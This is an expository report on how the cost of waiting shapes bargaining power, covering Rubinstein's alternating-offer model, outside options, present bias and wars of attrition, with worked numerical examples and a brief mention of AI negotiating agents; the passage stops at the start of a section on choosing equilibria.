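# Patience as Bargaining Power in Alternating-Offer Negotiations and Wars of Attrition

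## Why the cost of waiting matters in a negotiation

In bargaining, two sides who would both gain from a deal try to settle its terms. Each wants the agreement that favours it most, so talks take time, and both usually lose something by waiting. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) recounts that for years economists attributed the final division to "bargaining ability" but said little about what that ability was. The models it surveys focus instead on what each side loses while there is no deal.

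In a coal strike, the miners lose wages and the employer loses output. Before Britain's strike of 1984–85, Margaret Thatcher's government had the Coal Board, the state company that ran the pits, build up about a year's stock of coal. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, cites this as a way to reduce one's own losses from delay. Each week of the strike still hurt both sides, but the stockpile made it hurt the government a good deal less. The strike lasted about a year, and the miners went back without a settlement. The stockpile was only part of the reason, since many pits in Nottinghamshire kept working throughout.

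The general claim behind such cases is that when both sides lose by failing to agree, the side that loses less from waiting can often hold out for more. It is harder to say how often this holds and under what conditions.

### The basic terms

Muthoo's running example is a house sale. Aruna will sell her house for anything above £50,000, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. The surplus, meaning their combined gain from agreeing rather than never agreeing, is £20,000, and the price determines how they split it. If neither lost anything by waiting, Aruna could ask for £69,000 and Mohan could offer £51,000 every morning, and neither would have a reason to concede. The cost of delay, meaning everything a side loses per unit of time without agreement, gives them a reason. If delay costs them equally, Muthoo expects a price of about £60,000. If Mohan desperately needs somewhere to live and Aruna is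 in no hurry, he expects a price of around £69,000.

The theory measures a side's patience by its discount factor, written δ, which is the value now of one unit received one round later. If Mohan and Aruna exchange one offer a day, and Mohan regards £100 tomorrow as worth £90 today, his δ is 0.9, an unrealistically low figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The closer δ is to 1, the more patient the side. The discount rate, r, expresses the same preference per unit of time, and a lower rate means more patience. The two are related by δ = e^(−rΔ), where Δ is the length of a round. Someone with a discount rate of 5% a year has a discount factor of about 0.951 if a counter-offer takes a year to arrive and 0.99986 if it takes a day. Because the factor changes with the length of the round even when the person's patience does not, it is a mistake to compare discount factors across negotiations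 that run at different speeds.

An outside option is what a side can get by leaving the negotiation for good. Suppose Mohan would have paid Aruna £60,000, and another buyer makes her a firm offer of £59,000. The offer doesn't raise the price Mohan pays, because he knows she would be worse off taking it. If the other buyer offered £65,000 instead, Mohan would have to match it.

The cost of delay is very often private information, which one side knows and the other must guess. For example, Disney's channels, including ESPN and ABC, were unavailable on YouTube TV, Google's pay-television service, for 15 days from October 30, 2025, while the companies fought over fees. Analysts at Morgan Stanley put Disney's loss at roughly $30 million a week, or $4.3 million a day, according to Quartz's *Disney is losing millions a day in its fight with YouTube TV*. The sports-media site Awful Announcing multiplied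 a monthly fee of $15 by 10 million subscribers and got $150 million a month, or about $5 million a day. Disney later reported that the blackout had cut operating income in its sports segment by about $110 million, which Front Office Sports calculated as more than $7.3 million a day. These figures measure different things (revenue, fees and profit), so they can be compared only roughly, but both outside estimates were lower than the loss Disney reported. Disney, in turn, had to guess how many subscribers YouTube TV would lose. Consumer surveys suggested that people were overwhelmingly willing to cancel, as Axios reported in *Disney, YouTube TV reach distribution deal after two-week blackout* (2025), but people who say they will cancel don't always do it.

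The theory relies most on the remaining concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other from every point of the game onward. This rules out empty threats. Muthoo gives the example of an employee on £65,001 a year who demands a raise and threatens to leave for a job that pays £65,000. The employer can safely refuse because the employee, once refused, will do better by staying. Without this requirement, almost any outcome could count as an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues point out that if one player could commit to holding out for a share of any size, the other could do no better than accept the remainder, so the theory could not predict which share it would be.

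### Three things that pass for patience

In everyday speech, people call negotiators patient when they have a low discount rate, low running costs, or a low risk of losing the deal. A negotiator can have one of these without the others.

A side with a low discount rate doesn't much mind getting its gain later. Need usually raises the rate. Muthoo gives the example of people who have been out of work for a long time and will take a job at almost any wage, which lets employers keep most of the gain from hiring them. For the same reason, Muthoo expects poor countries to get worse terms than rich ones in trade talks.

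Running costs are the costs a side bears while the talks go on. A large strike fund lowers the cost of a week's stoppage for a union, and a full warehouse does the same for a firm, however much either side discounts the future. Running costs can even be negative. Aruna lives in her house while she haggles over it, and if she enjoys living there, she has less reason to hurry. A side can often lower its running costs before the talks begin, unlike its discount rate, though doing so is rarely free. Stockpiling a year's worth of coal, for example, means digging, moving and storing it.

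Discounting takes a percentage of whatever is at stake, while a running cost takes a fixed amount. At a discount rate of 1% a week, a week's delay costs £10,000 on a stake of £1 million and £100 on a stake of £10,000. A lawyer who charges £2,000 a week costs the same in both disputes, but after five weeks the fees would equal the entire smaller stake. The type of cost also affects the predicted division. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) shows that with fixed costs per round, a party whose costs are even slightly lower can win nearly everything, whereas with discount factors the split shifts gradually with each side's patience.

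The deal may also disappear while the two sides are still talking. For example, two firms may be arguing over how to share the returns from a new technology when an outsider invents a better one. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) treat this risk and time preference as separate motives for settling and build a model for each. If losing the deal means losing the whole gain, a side's effective discount rate is its ordinary discount rate plus the chance per unit of time that the deal is lost for good. Suppose a patient buyer discounts at only 5% a year but faces a 2% chance each week that the seller's firm collapses. That risk amounts to an annual rate of 104%, so the buyer should bargain like someone who discounts the future at 109% a year.

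A risk that threatens both sides equally also shrinks the advantage of the more patient one. If one side discounts at 5% a year and the other at 10%, the second is twice as impatient. But if the risk adds 104% to both rates, they become 109% and 114%, which are nearly the same. In the 1989 survey, bargaining power approaches equality as the risk of breakdown comes to outweigh time preference.

What each side has left if the talks collapse also matters. Muthoo supposes that the housing market might pick up at any moment and end the gains from trade between Aruna and Mohan. Aruna would then make £3,000 by selling to someone else, and Mohan would make £7,000 by buying elsewhere, so Aruna will refuse any price below £53,000 and Mohan any price above £63,000. If Aruna's fallback were worth £8,000 instead, the bottom of the range would rise to £58,000. She would be no more patient, but she would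 lose less if the talks collapsed while she waited. When both sides face the same chance of breakdown, the more risk-averse side will give up more to avoid it.

An investor with a fifty-year horizon is patient in one sense, but if its lawyers are expensive and a change in the law could kill the deal next month, it also has reasons to settle quickly. Those reasons probably matter more in the negotiation than its long horizon.

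### Solving a three-round game backwards

A three-round game shows how the cost of waiting affects each player's share of the surplus. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) uses this game, which Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth ran in 1989. Two players have 100 points to divide. Player 1 proposes a split in the first and third rounds, and player 2 proposes one in the second. The game ends as soon as someone accepts, and if player 2 refuses the last proposal, both get nothing. Player 1 is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.6 compared with 0.4 for player 2.

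We can solve the negotiation by backward induction, working out what happens in the last round and then using that answer to solve the round before.

In round three, player 2 can accept player 1's proposal or get zero. Player 2 will accept any positive amount, so player 1 can keep practically all 100 points, which rounds to a split of 100 to 0.

In round two, player 2 proposes. Player 1 knows that refusing would bring 100 points one round later, which are worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 points now. Player 1 will therefore reject anything below 60 and accept 60. Player 2 offers 60 and keeps 40, which is better than getting nothing in round three.

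In round one, player 2 can refuse and collect 40 points in round two, but to player 2 those are worth only 0.4 × 40 = 16 points today. Player 1 therefore offers 16, which is enough for player 2 to accept, and the game ends in the first round with a split of 84 to 16.

Written as a formula, player 2's share is 100 × δ₂ × (1 − δ₁). Player 2 does better by being more patient and worse when player 1 is more patient, as the general claim would have it. But patience accounts for only part of the lopsided result, which becomes clear when the discount factors change and everything else stays the same:

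| Player 1's δ | Player 2's δ | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 84 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 64 | 36 |

Swapping the two discount factors shifts the split by 20 points. Player 1 still gets a much larger share when less patient, because player 1 makes both the first and last proposals. Patience therefore explains only part of an 84 to 16 split. Rubinstein's theorem covers the case with no last round.

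In this solution, the players settle at once, and delay affects the outcome only through what each would lose by refusing. Real strikes and blackouts last for weeks, so they must differ from the game in some way. The reasoning assumes that both players care only about their own points, that each knows the other's discount factor, and that both can think three moves ahead and trust each other to do so. People may well violate all of these assumptions.

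### When nobody can split the prize

Some disputes are over a prize that can't be divided. For example, a town may have two shops but only enough customers for one. Both shops lose money every month, and whichever closes first leaves all the customers to the other. Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides incur losses for as long as they continue and the first to give up loses the prize.

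In the three-round game, player 1 could end the negotiation immediately by offering 16 points, because waiting was worth 16 points to player 2. The shopkeepers can't make such an offer. Each can only decide when to quit, so both actually lose from the delay until one of them does.

The outcome is also harder to predict. Binmore and colleagues describe a simplified version of this contest, in which two bargainers with incompatible demands each choose once, simultaneously, whether to hold out or concede. It has three equilibria. In two of them, one side concedes and the other holds out, and in the third, both choose at random. The winner of a longer contest of this kind depends on the two sides' concession rates, meaning the probability per unit of time that each gives up if it hasn't already. These rates can be counterintuitive, and the side with the lower cost of delay need not win.

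Interest in these old questions has revived because companies now let AI agents negotiate. Walmart, for example, uses language-model agents from Pactum to settle small contracts with thousands of suppliers. Such agents complete a round of offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu (2026) observe in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that a company can set its agent's patience separately from its own real cost of delay. The report next covers the rest of the theory, then the evidence from human experiments and markets, strikes, sovereign debt and AI agents, and then what, if anything, waiting costs an AI agent.

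## The patient side's share when offers alternate

In the three-round game, player 1 gained a good deal from making the last offer, and that gain had nothing to do with patience. Many real negotiations have no fixed last round, so backward induction has nowhere to start. Binmore and colleagues credit the Swedish economist Ingolf Ståhl, who published a book on bargaining in 1972, with the first study of alternating offers. His usual method needed a last round. For talks that could go on for ever, he assumed that preferences changed over time until at some point one side would rather yield than continue, and he reasoned backwards from there.

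Rubinstein's model has no such end point. Two players take turns proposing a division of the surplus until one accepts. Nothing binds them to their earlier offers, and if they never agree, both get nothing. In the simplest version, each discounts the future at a constant rate and knows the other's discount factor. Rubinstein proved in 1982 that this game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the second player accepts the first offer.

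The theorem depends on subgame perfection, which rules out empty threats. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, calls the model "a beautiful example of the bite created by subgame perfection". Suppose Mohan, whose discount factor is 0.8, announces that he will refuse anything less than 90% of the surplus. If Aruna offers 89% anyway, he will take it, because refusing will get him 90% a day later at best, which is worth only 72% to him today.

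### The proof

Most textbooks use a proof from Shaked and Sutton (1984), *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, a paper about a firm that can switch between rival workers. The proof shows that the best and worst shares a player could get across all equilibria are equal.

The surplus is 1, Aruna's discount factor is δ₁, and Mohan's is δ₂. When Aruna makes the first offer, her smallest possible equilibrium share is a and her largest is A. When Mohan makes the first offer, his smallest possible equilibrium share is m and his largest is M.

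Start with Aruna's offer. If Mohan refuses, he makes the next offer and gets at most M, which is worth δ₂M to him now. He will therefore accept anything above δ₂M, so Aruna can count on the rest:

a ≥ 1 − δ₂M

Now let Mohan make the offer. Aruna can refuse and get at least a in the next round, worth δ₁a now, so Mohan cannot keep more than what remains:

M ≤ 1 − δ₁a

Putting the second line into the first gives a ≥ 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁a), which rearranges to

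a ≥ (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

Exchanging best and worst in the same two steps gives A ≤ 1 − δ₂m and m ≥ 1 − δ₁A, so A ≤ (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). Aruna's worst share is at least this number and her best is at most this number, so she must get exactly this share.

If Aruna's discount factor is 0.9 and Mohan's is 0.8, she gets 0.2/0.28, or 0.714, of the surplus when she makes the first offer. When Mohan makes the first offer, he keeps 0.1/0.28, or 0.357, and she gets 0.643. On the £20,000 surplus in the house sale, the price would be £64,286 if she makes the first offer and £62,857 if he does.

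These shares form an equilibrium. Aruna always asks for 0.714 and refuses anything under 0.643. Mohan always offers her 0.643 and refuses anything that leaves him less than 0.286. If Aruna refuses 0.643, she gets 0.714 a day later, which is worth 0.9 × 0.714 = 0.643 to her today, so she gains nothing by waiting. Mohan doesn't gain by waiting either, because if he refuses 0.286, he gets 0.357 a day later, which is worth 0.8 × 0.357 = 0.286 to him today.

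The argument is still a kind of backward induction. We start knowing only that Aruna's share lies between 0 and 1. One pass through the two steps narrows the range to between 0.2 and 0.92, and ten passes narrow it to between 0.688 and 0.725. She would get 0.92 in a three-round game in which she made the last offer, and 0.2 in a two-round game in which Mohan did. As the game gets longer, it matters less who would make the last offer. With the discount factors of 0.6 and 0.4 from the earlier three-round game, player 1 gets 79 points out of 100, compared with 84 in that game. With the two factors swapped, player 1 gets 53, compared with 64. Player 1 is now the less patient player but still gets more than half, because a round's delay reduces the value of a share so much here that moving first is a large advantage.

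### Why they agree at once

Suppose Aruna asks for 0.8. Mohan refuses and offers her 0.643 the next day, which is worth 0.579 to her today, 0.135 less than if she had asked for 0.714. If she asks for less than 0.714, she gives Mohan more than he needs to accept. She can work out the exact point at which he would refuse, and he knows that she can, so neither learns or gains anything by waiting. As in the three-round game, the terms still depend on how much Mohan would lose from the delay if he refused.

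That exactness is also a weakness. Rasmusen (2020) points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that a proposer loses nothing by asking for more up to the point of refusal, beyond which the loss is suddenly prohibitive. In Rasmusen's own model, each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher raises both its share and the chance that the talks collapse. Two players with the same attitude to risk then split the surplus equally, because a player with the larger share would have more to lose from a collapse and would be less tough. In Rubinstein's game, a proposer faces this risk only if the other side's patience is hidden.

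### Offers in quick succession

Moving first matters less when the rounds are short. Using δ = e^(−rΔ), the first proposer's share is (1 − e^(−r₂Δ))/(1 − e^(−(r₁+r₂)Δ)). As Δ, the length of a round, shrinks towards zero, this approaches

r₂/(r₁ + r₂)

whoever moves first. If Aruna discounts at 1% a year and Mohan at 5%, Aruna gets 5/6 of the surplus. With one offer a year, moving first would be worth £167 to her out of the £20,000. With one offer a day, it would be worth 46 pence.

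Aruna's share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so she still gets five sixths if both are halved, to 0.5% and 2.5%. This is perhaps the oddest feature of the theory, since it implies that a difference in patience can be worth thousands of pounds even when a day's delay costs each side pennies.

The reason is that at the predicted split, a moment's delay costs both sides the same amount of money. Aruna stands to get £16,667 and loses 1% of it a year by waiting, while Mohan stands to get £3,333 and loses 5% a year, so each loses about £167 a year, or 46 pence a day. If Aruna's share were any larger, she would lose more than Mohan from each day of deadlock and would be the one under pressure. A patient side's advantage is therefore partly self-limiting, because a larger share also makes delay more expensive for it.

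The result depends heavily on there being no last round. If Aruna and Mohan exchanged offers daily and had a firm deadline a year away, Aruna would get about 99.5% of the surplus if she made the last offer and about 2.5% if Mohan did. At ordinary interest rates, a year is too short for the advantage of making the last offer to fade.

### Fixed costs per round

Rubinstein also solved the version with fixed costs per round. Suppose each day of haggling costs Aruna £100 and Mohan £101. If Aruna makes the first offer, she gets the entire £20,000. If Mohan makes it, he keeps £100, the amount another day would cost her, and she gets the other £19,900. If Mohan's daily cost were £99 instead, he would get nearly everything.

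In *The Bargaining Trap*, Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) explains why such a small difference has such a large effect. Whoever makes an offer can gain as much as refusing it would cost the other side. Aruna gains £101 each time she proposes and Mohan gains £100 each time he does, so every two rounds put her £1 further ahead. With no last round, these gains keep adding up. Under discounting, Aruna's cost of waiting would rise with her share until it matched Mohan's. Here it stays at £100 however much she wins, so her share keeps growing until Mohan has nothing left.

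This prediction is hard to take literally. To work up from nothing to £20,000 at £1 every two days, the players would have to reason through about 110 years of daily offers. If the two costs are exactly equal, the game has many equilibria, some with delay, and almost any split is possible. A £2 change in one side's cost can therefore move its predicted share from everything to practically nothing, and nobody knows a rival's costs that precisely. Even so, Schweighofer-Kodritsch notes that laboratory results have come closer to the theory with fixed costs than with discounting.

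The paper's main finding is that a fixed cost can leave a bargainer worse off than if the talks had never started. Rubinstein allowed only divisions of the surplus, which in the house sale means prices between £50,000 and £70,000. If Aruna can name any price up to some higher limit, Mohan will pay the limit, although the house is worth only £70,000 to him, because he loses £101 a day until they agree. If he has the right to walk away when responding to an offer, Aruna can charge £70,000 when she proposes, but no more.

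Most negotiators bear both kinds of cost, and the equal-cost rule shows how they combine. Suppose Aruna, with her 1% discount rate, also pays £10 a week to keep the talks going, while Mohan, at 5%, pays nothing. Delay then costs both sides the same when she has only 40% of the surplus. She loses £80 a year from discounting and £520 in expenses, and Mohan loses £600 from discounting his larger share. The £10 a week more than cancels out her fivefold advantage in patience. At £20 a week she would get practically nothing, so on stakes of this size running costs can easily matter more than discount rates.

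### A shared risk that the deal collapses

In the frequent-offer formula, a perfectly patient player, with a discount rate of zero, gets the whole surplus from any rival who discounts at all. This stops being true as soon as the deal might disappear. Let λ be the chance per year that it does, leaving both sides with nothing. Each side's effective discount rate is now r + λ, and the patient side's share becomes

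(r₂ + λ)/(r₁ + r₂ + 2λ)

A perfectly patient side facing a rival who discounts at 5% gets two thirds of the surplus if λ is also 5%. The table shows how quickly this advantage declines as λ rises. The last row uses the 2% weekly risk from the patient buyer example.

| Risk of collapse (λ), per year | Share at 0% against 5% | Share at 1% against 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
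| 5% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 104% | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A risk of 20% a year is not high for a business deal, and it removes most of the gain from being patient.

Binmore and colleagues show in their 1989 survey how to account for what each side would have left if talks collapsed. In the earlier example of the perfectly patient player, with λ at 5%, the patient side's share drops from 0.67 to 0.60 if a collapse would leave the impatient side with 0.2 instead of nothing. If the patient side had that fallback instead, its share would rise to 0.73. Either way, the fallback moves the split by a fifteenth of the surplus.

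### The Nash solution and risk aversion

These formulas connect to an older theory, John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem, which ignores offers and counter-offers. Nash set out conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. For example, no other agreement should make one side better off without making the other worse off, and identical players should be treated identically. The only agreement that meets all the conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what they would have without a deal. For two identical players, this is an equal split.

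Binmore and colleagues showed in 1986 that as the time between alternating offers shrinks, the equilibrium approaches a Nash solution, whether the players hurry because of discounting or because of the risk of breakdown. With discounting, each side's gain gets a weight of 1/r, where r is that side's discount rate, so the solution is asymmetric when the rates differ. For rates of 1% and 5%, the split maximises x⁵(1 − x), where x is the patient side's share, which gives that side five sixths. A shared risk of collapse at rate λ changes each weight to 1/(r + λ). Economists can therefore use Nash's formula in applied work and still explain where the weights come from.

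Nash's formula multiplies the two sides' utilities, meaning how much each side values its gain, and utility need not rise in proportion to money. Suppose the risk of breakdown is the only reason to hurry. Suppose also that Aruna cares only about the average outcome, while Mohan would accept a certain £25 in place of an even chance of £100 or nothing. If Mohan's utility is the square root of his gain, which fits that choice, the Nash solution gives Aruna two thirds and Mohan one third, although both face the same risk of breakdown.

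The same curve has the same effect when the players discount instead. If Mohan's utility is the square root of his gain, he bargains exactly like someone with utility proportional to money and twice the discount rate. A discount factor therefore measures patience only together with a scale for valuing money. The split depends on how much of its share each side would give up to avoid one more round, and in Rubinstein's model a player who would give up less never does worse.

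### Outside options

Binmore and colleagues observe that economists modelling wage negotiations often subtract outside options from the surplus before applying Nash's formula. If Mohan has an outside option worth 0.1 of the surplus and Aruna's bargaining share is five sixths, this method would give Mohan his 0.1 plus a sixth of the remaining 0.9, or 0.25 in total.

In the alternating-offers model, by contrast, an option to leave affects the split only if it is worth more than the player would get by bargaining. Mohan already gets 0.167 by bargaining, so he wouldn't leave for 0.1, and having that option doesn't change his share. If the option is worth 0.3, Aruna has to match it, so he gets 0.3 and she gets 0.7. He doesn't also get a sixth of the rest, because once she has matched the option, he gains nothing by leaving. Economists call this the outside option principle. It doesn't cover a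 fallback that arrives by accident, as when the deal collapses. That kind of fallback always affects the split, because neither side can decide to ignore it.

Muthoo applies the principle to bribery. Jake steals $1 million and a corruptible policeman catches him. If the policeman reports him, Jake loses the money and goes to prison, and the policeman gets nothing. The policeman would never choose nothing over a bribe, so his threat to report Jake is not credible, and a harsher sentence does not raise the bribe. If the two are equally patient, they split the million. This assumes the policeman has no other reason to report the theft, such as a reward or a fear of being caught.

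Muthoo's account of marriage includes both kinds of alternative. While divorce is unattractive to both spouses, the one who suffers less from constant argument gets the better terms. If divorce becomes attractive enough to one of them, the terms depend only on how attractive it is to that spouse, not on who can better stand the arguments. An impatient side with a good alternative can therefore avoid most of the disadvantage of impatience.

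The principle depends on when a side can leave. Binmore and colleagues assume that a player may leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve the terms. Avner Shaked studied deals made by telephone, in which a player can hang up as soon as the other refuses an offer. A proposer can then threaten to leave if the offer is refused. This threat is credible in some equilibria but not in others, so there is no longer a single predicted outcome.

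Abreu and Manea (2025) raise a more recent challenge in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*. An outside option is often another negotiation with an uncertain result. Suppose a seller has a car that one buyer values at £10,000 and another at £7,000. In each round the seller picks a buyer, and chance decides whether the seller or that buyer proposes a price. All three are equally patient. With only the first buyer, the price would be about £5,000. The outside option principle predicts that adding the second buyer will raise it to about £7,000.

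Abreu and Manea find that when the players are very patient, any price between £5,000 and £10,000 is possible in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The price can be low if everyone expects the seller to keep returning to whichever buyer has just turned her down, because the buyers then hardly compete. It can be high if the keener buyer expects the seller to respond to a refusal by spending several rounds in fruitless talks with the other buyer. The seller goes through with these talks because returning early would get her a worse price.

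The principle holds again if refusing an offer does not greatly raise a buyer's chance of trading relative to the other buyer's, and if the seller does not approach a buyer hoping the talks will fail. These conditions seem reasonable for most sales, but less obviously so when the seller has a history with one of the buyers, or when seeing talks with one buyer fail would put pressure on the other.

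### Present bias

Rubinstein's players discount at a constant rate, but many people care much more about a delay that starts now than about an equal delay later. They would choose £100 today over £105 next week, but £105 in 53 weeks over £100 in 52. Economists often describe this by multiplying a payment's value by δ for each week of delay, and once more by β, which is below 1, if the payment is delayed at all.

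Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2018), in *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, proved that the theorem still holds even though present-biased people keep changing their minds. If both players are present-biased, even weakly, there is still one equilibrium and they still agree at once. An early version of the paper, Kodritsch (2012), *On Time-Inconsistency in Bargaining*, explains that only the first round's delay affects the split. The old formula therefore still works, with βδ in place of δ.

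The bias can change the split greatly. Suppose Aruna and Mohan exchange weekly offers and both have a δ of 0.999, but Mohan also has a β of 0.95. They would share almost equally without the bias, but with it Aruna gets about 98%. Each refusal reduces the value of Mohan's share by about 5% and Aruna's by 0.1%. Kodritsch therefore warns against estimating bargaining power from people's long-term choices, since someone who saves sensibly for retirement may still be very impatient to settle this week.

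But present bias should weaken a bargainer only if agreeing today brings the gain today. In a house sale, the buyer may not move in for three months, so a week of haggling lengthens the wait from 13 weeks to 14. The gain is in the future either way, so Mohan's β applies to both dates and cancels out when the two are compared.

In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) add that the equilibrium is unique under any pattern of discounting, as long as the players' preferences between outcomes don't change from one round to the next. In their laboratory experiment, the more patient side had a real but small advantage.

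### When many outcomes are possible

Problems arise when people have the opposite of a present bias, meaning they are more patient about a delay that begins now than about one that begins soon. Kodritsch gives an extreme example in which Od and Eve divide a dollar. Waiting one round reduces the value of Eve's share by only 1%, but anything two or more rounds away is worth nothing to her. Od's discount factor is about 0.91. In the ordinary equilibrium, Od makes the first offer and Eve gets 90 cents.

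In another equilibrium, Od demands the whole dollar and Eve agrees. If she refused, she would propose next, and Od would accept no less than 91 cents. She could then settle for the other 9 cents, but she would prefer to make a demand Od would reject and wait one more round for 90 cents. Today those 90 cents are two rounds away and worth nothing to her. Because Eve can see that she would choose to wait, she has no reason to refuse now. Few people are much like Eve, but Kodritsch cites experiments in which most participants became less patient as the delay moved a little way into the future. In the 2018 paper, some preferences of this kind lead to delay, with offers rising gradually until the two sides agree.

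Round numbers can have a similar effect. Binmore and colleagues show that if two equally patient players must divide a dollar in whole cents, and their discount factor is above 0.99, every division is an equilibrium. A player who holds out for one more cent loses less than a cent by waiting, so the threat to refuse a slightly lower offer is credible. If Aruna and Mohan both discount at 5% a year and exchange daily offers in steps of £10, any price from £50,000 to £70,000 is an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues don't think this makes the theorem useless, because they believe people usually perceive money more finely than they perceive small differences in the cost of time, but that seems doubtful for a quick exchange of round-number offers.

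The theorem also fails with three players. In Shaked's example, three players take turns proposing a division, and both of the others must accept it. If their common discount factor is at least one half, any division can be an equilibrium, because the players can punish anyone who deviates by switching to a division that gives that player nothing. Patience makes these punishments easier to sustain, so it widens the range of possible outcomes in this game.

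Finally, in many disputes the players affect each other's earnings between offers, as when two firms undercut each other's prices while they negotiate a truce. Rubinstein's model leaves this out. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the players' actions determine what each earns in every round without agreement. The game can then have many equilibria, and two patient players who know everything about each other may still take a long time to agree.

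## Wars of attrition and why the weaker side may quit at once

When two shops are fighting over a town with enough customers for only one, the standard model of a war of attrition has an equilibrium in which the shop that loses less per month usually quits first. We would expect the opposite, and economists have argued for decades about whether to take that equilibrium seriously.

### From animal displays to a general theory

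The war of attrition model came from biology. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, wanted to explain how animals of the same species settle disputes without using dangerous weapons. When two stags lock antlers and push, the stronger one wins. In other contests, which he called displays, the animals never test each other's strength, and the one that continues longer wins. Both animals use up time and energy in the contest.

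Suppose the prize is worth v to each animal and each loses 1 per unit of time that the contest lasts. A population in which every animal persists for the same fixed time is unstable, because a mutant that persisted slightly longer would win every contest while losing almost nothing more. Maynard Smith concluded that persistence must be random, with an exponential distribution whose mean is v. An animal that has been displaying for an hour is then no more likely to leave in the next minute than one that has just begun. It should also give no sign of how much longer it will stay, because its opponent could exploit that. Observations of Siamese fighting fish agreed fairly well with this. Their contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end.

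In this equilibrium, each animal loses an average of v/2 by fighting, which equals the value of an even chance at the prize, so neither gains anything on average. Because v is only the difference between winning and losing, the species need not use up all its food in fighting over food. A bird that loses a territory, for example, can usually find a worse one elsewhere.

Maynard Smith's proof had a gap. Bishop, Broom and Southwell (2019), in *Chris Cannings*, recount that the mathematician Chris Cannings and Tim Bishop, then a doctoral student, completed the proof and in 1978 extended the model to prizes and costs that change over time. In their solution, the rate at which an animal gives up at any moment is the cost of continuing for that moment divided by the prize. Their model still gave both contestants the same prizes and costs. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition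 in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, dropped that restriction and described every equilibrium.

### When both sides quit at random

Suppose shop A loses £1,000 a month while both shops are open, and shop B loses £4,000. For either owner, having the only open shop is worth £10,000 more than closing. A is the stronger side in the usual sense, since it loses a quarter as much each month. Each owner knows the other's figures.

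B will choose at random between closing today and closing tomorrow only if the two are equally good. Another day costs B about £133. That is worth paying only if there is at least a 1.33% chance that A closes during the day, because 1.33% of £10,000 is £133. A day costs A only £33, so B needs to close with a probability of just 0.33% a day to keep A indifferent. In general,

A's concession rate = B's cost ÷ B's prize

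B's concession rate = A's cost ÷ A's prize

Per month, these rates are 4/10 = 0.4 for A and 1/10 = 0.1 for B. At any moment A is four times as likely to close as B, so the probability that A closes first is

0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80%

The stronger side, A, loses four times out of five. The two sides' quitting rates add up to 0.5 a month, so the contest lasts two months on average. On average, A spends £2,000 for a 20% chance of the £10,000 prize, and B spends £8,000 for an 80% chance, so neither expects a net gain. Their combined spending equals the value of the prize.

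A's concession rate depends on B's costs, not its own, because both sides must be indifferent between staying and conceding. B has high costs and will stay only if A is quite likely to concede, so A's rate has to be high. If A's costs doubled to £2,000 a month, A would concede at the same rate and B would concede twice as fast. The higher costs would therefore raise A's chance of winning from 20% to 33%.

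Impatience has the same perverse effect. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin 2004), lecture notes first written by Jeremy Bulow, includes in the cost of delay the discounting of what a side would get by conceding. Suppose two people each demand two thirds of a surplus, and whoever concedes gets the remaining third. Winning is then worth an extra third, and a year's delay costs each person their discount rate times a third, so the ratio of cost to prize is the discount rate. With rates of 1% and 5% a year, the more patient person concedes first five times out of six. In Rubinstein's game, the same rates give that person five sixths of the surplus.

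*Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) calls the prediction implausible. It is also doubtful because A is indifferent between closing and staying, so nothing holds A's rate at exactly 0.4. If B believed the rate was 0.39, staying open would cost more than it was worth, and B would close immediately. If B believed it was 0.41, B would never close, and A would have no reason to go on paying. Bishop and colleagues cite a theorem by Reinhard Selten that no random strategy of this kind is evolutionarily stable in a wide class of contests between unlike opponents.

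### Equilibria in which one side quits at once

In another equilibrium, B closes on the first day and A plans never to close. B would only lose money by staying open, and A gets the prize without losing any, so neither could do better by changing its plan. The reverse is also an equilibrium. A closes on the first day because B plans never to close, even though B loses four times as much.

Subgame perfection ruled out Mohan's threats in Rubinstein's game, but it doesn't rule out B's plan, even though the plan sounds like an empty threat. If A failed to close on the first day, B would still expect A to close on the second, and £133 is a small price to pay for £10,000. The same is true on every later day. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, points out that the threat to fight for ever is costless here, since A gives in before B has to carry it out.

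Hendricks and colleagues show that there are also equilibria in between, in which one side, but never both, quits at the start with some probability. If it doesn't, both sides then quit at the random rates. For example, if B closes at the start with a probability of 50%, A wins 60% of the time. A's chance of winning can be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on which side might quit at the start and how likely it is to do so. Knowing both sides' costs and prizes exactly is therefore not enough to predict who will win.

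In practice, something outside the model may decide who quits. Maynard Smith showed that any visible difference between the contestants can do so, even one that doesn't affect how long either could last. If the animal that arrived first always stays and the other always leaves, neither gains by breaking the rule. In an experiment by Hans Kummer, a male hamadryas baboon spent 15 minutes with an unfamiliar female while a second male watched. When Kummer let the second male in, it avoided a conflict. Kummer later reversed the males' roles with another female, and the first arrival again kept her. A similar convention between shopkeepers might favour whichever shop opened first, regardless of their monthly losses.

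### Ways of choosing an equilibrium

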